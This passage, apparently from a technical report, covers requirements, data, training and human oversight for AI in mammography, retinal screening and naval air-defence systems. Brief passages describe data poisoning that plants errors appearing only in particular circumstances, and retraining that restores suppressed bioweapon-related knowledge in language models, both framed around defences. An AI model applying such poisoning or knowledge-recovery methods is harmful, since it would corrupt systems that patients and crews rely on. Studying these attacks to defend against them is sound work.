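When AI replaces people or older software, JSP 936 requires the project to consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, the team may aim for performance that is "globally at least equivalent", meaning the AI performs no worse overall than what it replaces. The ministry applies similar reasoning to safety. For instance, if software takes over route planning from people, the risk of failure should be no greater than before.

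Software can match a human reader overall and still perform much worse for one group. Suppose 80 women in a screening programme have cancer, 30 of them with dense breasts. The reader finds 24 of those 30 and 44 of the other 50, or 68 in all. The software finds 20 of the 30 and 49 of the 50, or 69 in all. It would pass the overall test but fail the requirement in the table, because its sensitivity for women with dense breasts is 67%, compared with the reader's 80%.

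The comparison also needs a reliable measure of how well the existing approach performs. Screening programmes can estimate this, but navies have data on so few real attacks that they would have to rely heavily on exercises and simulators, where people expect something to happen.

### When conditions fall outside the domain

JSP 936 requires projects to define and demonstrate how a system will respond appropriately to inputs they can reasonably expect from outside the domain it was designed for. The Ministry of Defence concedes that projects are unlikely to identify every such input. Testing must therefore cover the edges of that domain and some cases beyond it, and the risk analysis should allow for an enemy who deliberately pushes the system to those limits or past them.

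The software first has to detect that something is wrong. Some checks are simple, such as reading the model of X-ray machine from the image file. It is harder to spot a normal-looking image from a kind of patient who was rare in the training data, because a model can give a confident answer to an unfamiliar case. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), FUTURE-AI recommends continuous quality control of inputs and outputs, and calibrated information about uncertainty. If the software is calibrated, about 10% of the women it gives a 10% chance of cancer have the disease.

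The team then has to decide whether the system should fail safe or keep operating in a reduced form. A screening tool can usually abstain and pass the images to a radiologist, but the programme needs enough staff to read them. If the software replaces the second reader for 100,000 women a year and abstains in 5% of cases, that means 5,000 extra readings a year. A combat system cannot simply switch itself off during an attack, so it needs a reduced mode that leaves the crew with the sensor data and basic alerts.

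The fastest threats may leave no time for anyone to take over. Boardman and McNeish say that in close-range defence, for example, a person may be unable to supervise in real time. People then have to exercise control earlier, by deciding where and when the crew may use the system and what will make it stop.

### Two eye-screening systems

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Treatment works best before sight deteriorates, but in the United States fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should. An ordinary clinic can photograph the retina, and software can check the photographs for damage.

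The American system IDx-DR was intended to detect more than mild retinopathy in adults with diabetes who had not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy, at general medical clinics, with no specialist reading the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) sets out what this unusually demanding use required beyond accuracy. The system had to give the operator immediate feedback on image quality and produce a result for nearly every patient during the visit.

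A separate algorithm therefore checked focus, colour, exposure and field of view within seconds, so that staff could retake a poor photograph while the patient was still there. If they could not get enough good images, the software prompted them to widen the patient's pupils with eye drops. The operators were existing clinic staff with four hours' training.

The developers locked the software before the trial. Its sensitivity had to exceed 85% and its specificity 82.5%, targets the developers had discussed beforehand with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices. The trial enrolled 900 people at ten clinics, and the researchers could fully analyse 819. For comparison, expert photographers took more extensive images, which an independent reading centre graded.

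IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be a little below the target. Another 40 people did not have a completed expert grading, and if the software had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity would have been 80.7%. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, where the experts graded the same limited images that the software analysed.

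The image-quality requirement seems to have worked. Of the people with a completed expert grading, 96.1% received a result from the software, although almost a quarter of participants needed eye drops. The researchers also noted that the system was not built to find other eye problems. Of 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, six received a negative result for retinopathy. A patient could easily take that to mean their eyes are healthy, so the clinic needs to explain what the test covers.

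Google's system had trouble in Thailand with conditions that its accuracy figures did not reflect. An earlier validation had analysed 25,326 Thai images, all clear enough to grade. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics. The nurses had been emailing photographs to eye specialists and typically waiting one or two weeks for an answer, so a result within minutes could have been a great improvement.

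The software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and some spent time retaking or editing rejected pictures. Beede and colleagues found that nurses were frustrated when they saw no disease in a rejected image, because the patient still had to visit a specialist on another day. The images also had to be sent over the internet for analysis. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

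The Thai programme appears to have lacked at least three requirements that could have exposed these problems earlier:

- a minimum share of patients who get a result when nurses take the photographs in their usual rooms
- a maximum waiting time over the clinics' own internet connections, or a way to work offline
- a route for ungradable images that does not automatically send the patient to a specialist

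The team added the third during the study. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede (2020) explains that eye specialists began to review ungradable images alongside the patient's records before deciding on a referral. This reduced unnecessary travel and missed work.

The two studies do not fairly compare early requirements with late ones, because the countries, clinics and staff differed, and Google's researchers were in the clinics to find such problems before widespread use. Good planning also does not guarantee good photographs. The medical news outlet MDedge describes an American study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs taken by medical assistants in primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% of those taken by a trained photographer in specialist clinics.

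In April 2018, IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore) became the first diagnostic AI system that the FDA authorised to work without a clinician interpreting the result. Its manufacturer reports use in more than 1,000 clinics and accepts liability by contract, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026). *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) cites a later Dutch study in which sensitivity was between 79% and 91%, depending on the standard graders used. There is also evidence that immediate results help patients complete screening. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026) cites a randomised trial, ACCESS, in which an autonomous AI system raised the completion rate among young people with diabetes to 100%.

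Google's programme later published results from a larger Thai study, which ran from December 2018 to March 2020. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports that, across 7,651 patients, the system was 94.7% accurate in detecting sight-threatening disease. A specialist checked every image as a safety measure, so the study did not test the software alone. According to a commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, this was the first time the system had worked in real time, at the point of care, within Thailand's national screening programme.

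### Legal and ethical review during development

Military projects also have to turn legal rules into requirements. Lawyers often review a new weapon late in its acquisition, when there is little room to redesign it if they raise a serious objection. Athena AI, an Australian project, brought lawyers in near the start. Its software alerts the operator when it detects people or objects that forces are not allowed to attack, such as civilians, people who are surrendering or injured, and objects marked with medical symbols.

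*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. A former military legal officer wrote scenarios involving difficult decisions based on limited intelligence, and the developers used these to design the screen and the rules behind it. In workshops during 2019, lawyers, ethicists and human-factors specialists considered how the law might be expressed in code, and the result was a 70-page framework. The team reviews it every six months against the model's performance, changes in the law and advice from weapons reviewers. A separate table lists the ethical risks, what the team will do about each one, who is responsible and the deadline.

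This made some legal duties specific enough to test. For example, the duty to respect people who surrender became the task of recognising signs of surrender, with a measurable error rate. But members of the project wrote the account, which includes no accuracy figures and no comparison with a project that left legal review until later. Independent testing of how people performed with the system was still under way. The account shows that early legal review is feasible, but not whether it prevents mistakes.

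A hazard analysis of Athena AI would also have to cover what operators infer when the software doesn't flag something. If it usually flags ambulances, operators may start to assume that an unflagged vehicle is a permitted target, even though the camera may have had a poor view of the red cross. The team trains operators to know when to cross-check the AI's information, which should help. Roberson and colleagues also report that the project's records made applications beyond the original scope possible. Each of these would need its own statement of intended use and its own hazard analysis.

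### Whether late changes cost far more

The economic argument for early requirements relies heavily on a graph that the software engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981. It shows that in large projects, the cost of correcting an error rose about a hundredfold as the project moved from requirements through design, coding and testing to use. Boehm's data came from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs in the 1970s, and the curve was much flatter for small projects. A plausible explanation for the increase is that one mistaken sentence in a specification can affect hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of instructions.

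Menzies, Nichols and colleagues looked for the same effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 (*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, 2016). For each defect, they recorded the stages at which developers introduced and removed it, and how long removing it took. The median time for a requirements error was 13 minutes if developers caught it when reviewing the requirements and 24 minutes if they caught it in system testing. For design errors, the corresponding figures were 11 and 13 minutes. Nearly all such differences were too small or too variable to be statistically distinguishable. The one clear exception was a threefold increase in the time taken for planning errors that developers fixed while testing individual units of code.

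The result undermines the hundredfold figure as a general rule, but its limits matter for medicine and defence. The data don't cover corrections after delivery, which may involve patients, crews and regulators. Half the projects lasted 61 days or less, half the teams had six people or fewer, and only 15 of the 171 projects were for medical devices. All the projects used a development process with systematic early reviews, and developers removed 44% of the defects before coding began. This early work may have kept the later corrections easy.

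Menzies and colleagues cite an older case that supports the same conclusion. On a million-line missile defence system, design changes took about twice the effort of changes to code and tests, and the cost of fixes rose only slowly during coding and testing. Boehm attributed this to the developers' early work to remove risks from the overall design. There are few other good data. Menzies and colleagues found only nine sources based on real projects, including Boehm's original four, and could no longer obtain most of the underlying figures.

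None of these studies measures how much work it takes to change a trained model. Changing a threshold may take minutes, while correcting a shortage of training images of dense breasts could take years. The developers would need images with known outcomes, and a woman's all-clear is only reasonably certain after her next screening. They would then have to retrain and retest the software. In Thailand, the team could change how ungradable images were handled during the study, but the software would have needed retraining to read darker photographs, and the team had little control over the quality of internet connections. Early effort is therefore best spent on data, sensors, record-keeping and infrastructure, while thresholds and referral routes can wait for the first trials with users.

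## Choosing data and training the model

Developers train a model to read mammograms by giving it many images with known outcomes and adjusting its internal numbers (parameters) until its scores match those outcomes. This process doesn't specify which features of an image matter. If most of the women with cancer came from one hospital and most of the healthy women from another, the model can match most of the outcomes by recognising the hospital. This is called shortcut learning, where a model relies on a cue that predicts the outcome in the training data but has no dependable connection with the disease. It can happen even if every image is labelled correctly.

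### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known demonstration, and used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. About 34% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York showed signs of pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and in Indiana. The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

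A model trained to detect pneumonia on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861. Another network could identify which hospital system had produced an image, with over 99.9% accuracy for Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but the network could also identify the source from most regions of an image without the token.

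Suppose a model has learned only to distinguish hospital A from hospital B, and raises an alarm for every patient at A.

| | Patients | With pneumonia | Alarms | Cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 1,000 | 380 | 1,000 | 380 |
| Hospital B | 2,000 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B together | 3,000 | 400 | 1,000 | 380 |
| Hospital C, where images look like B's | 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

On the combined data, the model detects 380 of the 400 sick patients, a sensitivity of 95%. It correctly identifies 1,980 of the 2,600 healthy patients, a specificity of 76%. Because the model gives only two possible scores, its AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, about 0.86. At hospital C, it detects none of the sick patients, and its AUC is 0.5.

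The model is useless within hospital A or hospital B, so developers can look for this problem by calculating results separately for each hospital. The model that Zech and colleagues trained on images from both sites scored 0.931 on the combined images, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images.

They also deliberately varied the pneumonia rates in the training data. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the model scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the internal score rose to 0.899 but the Indiana score fell to 0.641, so a developer who saw only the internal scores would have chosen the model that did worse in Indiana.

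Using data from a single hospital doesn't necessarily solve the problem. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. A network identified the department correctly for every image tested.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took their positive X-rays from one collection and their negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained models this way and found that the models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Moving a left-or-right marker from a positive X-ray to a negative one raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

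DeGrave and colleagues also warned that testing a model at another hospital can miss a shortcut. Such a test only reveals shortcuts that fail at the new hospital. The models in their study relied partly on how patients were positioned, which differed between positive and negative images in both of their datasets.

### Whether current imaging models still use shortcuts

Many developers now start from a foundation model, which someone else has trained on a large collection of images, and adapt it to their own task. These models still encode where an image came from. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 public models released between 2020 and 2026. Agreement between models on which chest X-rays were similar depended more on the source dataset and the angle of the X-ray than on the medical findings.

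A model may contain information about an image's source, such as the scanner, that the final classifier never uses. Finding that information therefore does not prove that a diagnosis relies on it, a distinction drawn in the review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026). To show reliance, researchers have to remove or reverse the cue and see whether the diagnosis changes, or at least show that the errors follow the cue. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) showed that errors followed the cue for ten models that analyse microscope images of tissue. When classifiers built on these models mistook one cancer type for another, the cause was often that the image resembled images of the other type from the same medical centre.

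*Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) started with 5,997 breast-screening cases from Newfoundland and Labrador, of which only 149 were suspicious. Adding confirmed abnormal cases from two public datasets lowered the AUC on Newfoundland images from 0.737 to 0.644 with one dataset, 0.640 with the other and 0.620 with both. At a fixed threshold, sensitivity fell from 66% to between 53% and 55%.

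All the normal images still came from Newfoundland, so coming from anywhere else had become a sign of disease. The same network could tell almost perfectly which dataset an image came from, even though the researchers had processed every image identically. They trained only a final layer on top of one existing model, so a fully retrained model might cope better. Even so, a team that makes up a shortage of cancers in dense breasts with images from elsewhere would also need images of healthy women from the same sources.

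The evidence on chest X-rays is weaker. A chest drain treats a collapsed lung, so a model that detects drains will find patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite an older model with an AUC of 0.940 for patients with drains and 0.770 for those without. For MedCLIP, a model trained on images and medical text, they measured 0.840 and 0.812. They still saw signs of a shortcut in how the model's confidence changed from layer to layer, but three of the five images they inspected showed drains that were missing from the labels.

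Some shortcuts are easy to find before training. In *Label leakage through file headers*, Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026) tried to predict diagnoses in public mammography datasets from information that should be irrelevant. In a public copy of a Saudi dataset, the width and height of the image files separated suspicious from normal cases with an AUC of 0.979. They propose that developers stop and investigate if any such check reaches an AUC of 0.60. However, a dataset can pass the checks and still contain a shortcut. Part of a Chinese dataset passed the planned checks, but the serial numbers in its patient identifiers were later found to predict cancer with an AUC of 0.993.

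Who assembles the data may matter too. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that positive and negative COVID-19 images differed in sharpness and contrast in a dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three curated by medical professionals. Four datasets are too few to establish why.

### Under-represented groups

Ordinary training makes the average error on the training data as small as possible:

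minimise over θ: (1/n) × Σᵢ loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, n is the number of training examples, xᵢ is an image and yᵢ is its correct label. The loss is a penalty that grows as the prediction gets further from the label. If women with very dense breasts supply 3% of the images, those images have 3% of the weight in this sum, so the model can do badly on them and still have a low average loss.

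When a group is small, it is also hard to tell whether a model is failing for that group. *MamaDino* (2026) found that a model predicting breast cancer risk over three years coped well with a change between two scanner manufacturers, but there were too few cases from a third manufacturer and from some ethnic groups to draw firm conclusions. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) found that a cancer detection model had significantly lower sensitivity on images from one type of scanner in a dataset dominated by another type.

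Worst-group training changes the objective:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of [(1/n_g) × Σ loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), summed over the examples in group g]

In worst-group training, developers calculate the average loss for each group and reduce whichever is highest. This usually lowers average accuracy somewhat. A standard test uses photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports that on this test, ordinary training gave 97.3% accuracy on average and 72.6% in the worst group, while worst-group training gave 93.5% and 91.4%.

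Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on who the errors affect. A screening programme would probably accept a small loss in average performance to avoid missing over a quarter of the cancers in one group. The method only protects groups recorded in the data, so the people collecting the images have to record breast density at the time. Even then, a group of 30 women may be too small to learn from, however much weight it receives.

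### Training for attacks that have not happened

A navy has an extreme version of the same problem because it has few real attacks to learn from. Developers use exercises instead, but the friendly pilots who play the enemy follow safety rules that an attacker would ignore, and simulated missiles behave only as their programmers expect.

Simulation can also create a shortcut. Suppose all the civil aircraft in the training data come from real radar recordings and all the attackers come from a simulator. Any trace of the simulator, such as unusually smooth tracks, then identifies an attacker perfectly, as the source of an image did in the COVID-19 datasets. A model that relied on this shortcut would also score well on a test set that mixed recorded airliners with simulated attacks. One remedy is to include simulated airliners and real aircraft flying attack profiles, and to pass every track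 through the same processing.

The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025), published by the European Defence Agency, warns that developers typically train and test models on only a few curated datasets, without safeguards for future scenarios. It accepts synthetic data for early experiments and simulated data for the next stage. It also warns of feedback loops, in which a system influences the data later used to train it. This could happen with a warship's records if crews usually accepted the software's ranking and developers then treated the crews' decisions as correct labels.

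An opponent will also study how the system works. Besides flying along an airline route, they might send a false identification signal, release decoys or jam the radar. Civilian engineering methods rarely allow for such attacks. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main question for defence is what engineers must add to proven civilian technology before it can be trusted under these conditions. It recommends an open benchmark for robustness between 2027 and 2029.

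Some attackers target the model itself through data poisoning, which means tampering with the training data so that the model learns an error useful to them. The error may appear only in particular circumstances, so ordinary tests can miss it. The main protections are to control who can add data, record where each item came from and keep earlier versions for comparison. The TAID Working Group wants projects to track versions of their code, models and datasets from the earliest stage, because versioning problems can be costly later. Hospitals face the same threat, and *A Design Framework for operationalizing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Moreno-Sánchez, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) lists poisoning among the risks that medical developers must address.

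An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered to make a trained model give a wrong answer. The change may be too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training prepares the model by searching for harmful changes during training:

minimise over θ: (1/n) × Σᵢ max over changes δ no larger than ε of loss(θ; xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)

For each training example, the developers search for the change, within a size limit, that most increases the model's error, and train the model to answer correctly despite it. Madry, Makelov and colleagues tested this in 2018 on small photographs of ten kinds of object. Accuracy under a strong attack rose from 3.5% to 45.8%, while accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. The search also slows training.

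The protection covers only the kind of change that the developers chose to search for, such as small changes to a radar image. It doesn't cover an aircraft that turns onto an airline route to pass as an airliner. Comparing several sensors and training against people who are trying to fool the system would probably help a combat system more against that kind of deception.

### Fairness corrections at new hospitals

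If early safeguards were clearly better, corrections made during training should still work when another hospital adopts the model. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, using ordinary training and five alternatives, including worst-group training. With ordinary training, the share of enlarged hearts the model missed differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Some corrections closed this gap with little change in overall AUC.

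The improvement in fairness often did not transfer to other datasets. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, such as collapsed lung by sex and race. In five of them, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more, fairness in Boston was weakly related to fairness elsewhere. Overall accuracy transferred much more reliably.

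A method that trains the model to discard information about the patient's group produced the smallest average fairness gaps at new sites. When Yang and colleagues used only the Boston data to choose between finished models, picking the one that revealed least about patients' groups worked better than picking the one with the smallest fairness gap. But discarding such information can do harm when it is medically relevant, as sex is for breast cancer. For some diagnoses, fairer models also gave less reliable probabilities.

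Yang and colleagues did not test corrections made after training. The simplest is to set a different alarm threshold for each group. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), Cruz and Hardt compared this kind of correction with many methods that act before or during training. Across thousands of models, none of the other methods achieved a better combination of fairness and accuracy. This result undermines the idea that fairness has to be achieved during training, although the study used tables of personal information rather than medical images and did not examine moving a model to a new hospital.

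However, a lower threshold for dense breasts would mean recalling more healthy women. Only a model that has learned more about dense breasts could find more cancers without increasing these recalls.

### Late fixes that did as well

A late fix worked well for the photographs of birds. In 2022 Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson took a finished model that had relied on the background and retrained only its last layer, using a small set of images balanced between the groups. Accuracy reached 92.9% in the worst group and 94.2% on average, both slightly better than with worst-group training. The model had apparently learned what the birds looked like as well as the backgrounds, and retraining the last layer changed which of these it used.

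Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*. They continued training ten finished models for tissue samples to reduce the influence of the scanner and staining method. The average robustness score, which measures how strongly a model's representation of an image reflects biology relative to the medical centre, rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Average performance on slide-level tasks such as grading tumours also improved slightly, from 54.9 to 56.6.

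For one of these models, the researchers compared images from five Dutch centres that were not used in the correction. The images had clustered by centre before the correction, but afterwards they clustered by whether the tissue contained cancer. Not all of the weakest models caught up with the best. Phikon rose only from 0.48 to 0.63, while the best model had scored 0.89 before any correction. Filiot and colleagues changed the models themselves, so a manufacturer that did this would be changing its product's design and would have to test the product again.

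A hospital often cannot retrain a model it has bought, but the review of foundation models also describes a correction that filters the model's output without changing the model. The filter reduced the AUC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for detecting disease fell from 0.982 to 0.961. Other late corrections have been less effective. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a study of 20 models for tissue samples found that standardising the stain colours and adjusting the models' output for each batch could not eliminate the drop in performance between medical centres.

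Even resistance to adversarial inputs can sometimes be added after training. In 2022 Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues put a ready-made program for removing noise in front of an ordinary image classifier, without retraining either. This guaranteed 71% accuracy on a standard set of photographs under any change to the images up to a certain size, 14 percentage points better than the previous best. The method has to classify many noisy copies of each image, which could be too slow for a combat system.

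These results contradict the general claim that such properties have to be built in, but the late fixes depended on suitable data. Kirichenko and colleagues needed images labelled by group, and a hospital needs enough patients with known outcomes to set separate thresholds. None of these methods would replace missing images of dense breasts.

### Removing knowledge from a language model

The claim is better supported where the aim is to keep a model from knowing something and an opponent can retrain it. Developers of language models can filter dangerous material out of the training text, or train on everything and try to suppress the knowledge afterwards. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), using models with 6.9 billion parameters and text that could help someone make biological weapons. They then tried to restore the knowledge by further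 training. The models trained on filtered text resisted up to 10,000 steps of this, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added afterwards, and filtering did not noticeably harm their unrelated abilities.

Rathi and Radford reported a related result in January 2026, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual words and word fragments, rather than whole documents, from the training text. Their largest filtered model was as poor at medical text as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering was more effective in larger models.

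A likely explanation is that suppression leaves much of the knowledge in the model's parameters, where a little retraining can recover it, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject from the beginning. This matters most when opponents can obtain and alter the model, as with a published model or one on captured equipment. A hospital that controls its own software has less reason to worry. Even after filtering, the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained could still use dangerous information included in a question, so a developer would also need later safeguards, such as controls on who can use the model and what documents it can search.

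## How people use the system's advice

Software that reads mammograms or ranks aircraft usually gives advice, and a radiologist or an officer then decides what to do with it. They can fail to use good advice or be misled by bad advice. Designers influence both through how they divide the work, what they show on the screen and which cases the software leaves to a person.

### Dividing the work

The main questions are who detects a possible danger, who decides what to do about it, who can stop an action, and how much time each has. The table gives typical answers for the two example systems.

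| Arrangement | Who detects | Who decides | Who can stop or correct it | Time for the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces one of two readers | Software and radiologist, separately | A third reader or a meeting, if they disagree | The radiologist, by asking for a recall | About half a minute per case |
| AI marks suspicious areas | Software and radiologist, together | The radiologist | A second reader, if there is one | About half a minute per case |
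| AI ranks air threats | Software and operators | The commanding officer | The officer, until launch | From under a minute to several minutes |
| Automatic close-range defence | Software | Software, within limits set beforehand | The crew, by switching it off | A few seconds |

These arrangements can have unintended effects on people's behaviour. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that if software sorts the images, a radiologist may get a list with far more cancers than usual and unconsciously judge differently. Marking suspicious areas involves the most interaction between software and radiologist, so it particularly needs testing with radiologists before hospitals adopt it. The Swedish MASAI trial used both sorting and marking.

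On a warship, the designers can work out in advance how much time the crew will have to respond. Suppose a missile appears 60 seconds before impact and the ship's own missile needs 20 seconds to reach it. The crew must then fire within 40 seconds. If the software takes 5 seconds to form a track, the officer takes 20 to check it and the crew takes 5 to carry out the order, 10 seconds remain. A second check of the same length would not fit, so the crew could not follow a procedure that required one.

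An operator may also lose the ability to stop an action after it has begun. A human factors annex to the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) describes a fictional operator who flies an armed drone towards enemy vehicles. Because jamming may cut her video link, she can enable an automatic mode that lets the drone finish the attack alone. Once the link fails, she can't call off the attack, and the drone's software can't tell friendly vehicles from enemy ones. Her real control is choosing where and when to enable the automatic mode.

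Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army's research laboratory, describe "meaningful human control" as something a person lacks if they press a button because a computer indicates they should, without understanding the situation. The crews in the *Vincennes* and Patriot missile accidents had some power to hold fire, but it was not enough.

### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

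An interpretable model is one whose workings a person can follow directly, such as a short list of rules or a points score. Most models that analyse images are not interpretable, so developers often add a post hoc explanation, which uses a separate method to account for the trained model's output. For images, this is usually a heat map that colours the areas that supposedly influenced the result most.

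The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of relying on explanations of black-box models. An explanation can't match the original model perfectly, because if it did, nobody would need the original. If an explanation matches the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which those are. Heat maps also show which parts of an image the model used, but not how it used them. In Rudin's example, the heat maps for "husky" and "flute" look much the same on a photograph of a husky.

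Rudin also disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate. When the data consist of a few meaningful measurements, simple models often do as well as complex ones. This makes the argument stronger for threat evaluation than for mammography. A ranking based on speed, height, course and transponder replies could show an officer that an aircraft gained three points for not replying. If the officer knows that the ship's own equipment has been missing replies all morning, they can discount those points.

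Radiologists can't interpret a single pixel of a mammogram, so an interpretable model has to use larger features. In 2021 Barnett, Rudin and colleagues built a model that classifies the edges of a breast mass by comparing them with earlier examples. They found it was no less accurate at this than an ordinary network trained on the same data. But describing a mass that someone has already found is a much narrower task than reading a whole screening examination.

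In 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested heat maps by replacing a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, until the network had lost everything it had learned. A heat map that reflected the network's reasoning should have changed completely. The maps from two methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, barely changed and resembled the output of a simple program that traces edges. Two other methods, including ordinary Grad-CAM, passed the test.

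Passing this test doesn't make a heat map useful for a particular patient. Health Education England, which trained NHS staff, describes software for detecting collapsed lungs whose Grad-CAM maps highlight the same regions in most patients, whether or not the lung has collapsed. The maps show roughly which regions the model uses in general, but a doctor could easily mistake them for evidence about the individual patient.

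Others reply that tested accuracy matters more than explanation. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that plausible explanations have often misled doctors, while careful trials have identified treatments that work for unknown reasons. In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam similarly recommended thorough validation over explanations of individual results.

However, a test only covers the conditions in which someone ran it. The chest X-ray models that recognised hospitals also did well in tests. If heat maps from several hundred images repeatedly highlight a metal marker, a developer learns that the model may be relying on it, which the accuracy figure didn't show. Explanations therefore seem more useful to developers who examine many cases than to a radiologist who is deciding about one. There is little reason to choose another kind of model when an interpretable one is equally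 accurate. If the interpretable model is less accurate, good test results for similar patients help a radiologist more than a heat map does.

### Honest confidence

A calibrated system should be right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Health Education England warns that networks often fall short of this, for example by being right only 70% of the time at that confidence level. It adds that the harm is greater when users are not experts, because they know too little to correct the mistakes.

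The illustrative table below shows how a system can be right overall but misleading about particular groups. It covers 10,000 women, 80 of whom have cancer.

| Stated chance of cancer | Women | Cancers expected | Cancers present | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8,000 | 8 | 16 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1,500 | 15 | 18 | 1.2% |
| 8% | 400 | 32 | 26 | 6.5% |
| 25% | 100 | 25 | 20 | 20% |
| Total | 10,000 | 80 | 80 | 0.8% |

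The total is exactly right, but the women whom the software rates as lowest risk have twice the stated risk. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that a program is useful. A program that gave every woman a 0.8% chance of cancer would be perfectly calibrated but not help anyone.

Many products display a score that isn't a probability. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the radiologist Filippo Pesapane reminds trainees that a score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer. Designers who show such a score should either convert it into a tested probability or label it so that nobody reads it as one.

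Calibration is one of the easier properties to add afterwards. In 2017 Guo, Pleiss and colleagues divided a finished network's raw scores by a single number, chosen using data the network had not trained on. On one set of photographs, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 16.5 to 1.3 percentage points. The correction does not change which answer scores highest. For a rare disease such as breast cancer, developers would usually need a second number to shift all the scores up or down.

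However, the correction may not hold elsewhere. When Google tried its mammography software at 12 NHS sites, the images differed enough from the earlier ones that the alarm threshold needed resetting, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Each site therefore needs a plan to collect enough local cases with known outcomes to check the figures.

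### When the system should abstain

A simple rule for when the machine should abstain and pass a case to a person is to compare two losses. Let p be the probability that the machine's answer is wrong, E the loss from such an error, and R the loss from having a person review the case.

- If the machine's answer stands, the expected cost is p × E.
- If a person who makes no mistakes reviews the case, the cost is R.

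The case should go to a person when p × E > R, or equivalently when p > R ÷ E. The engineer C. K. Chow published a rule of this kind in 1970.

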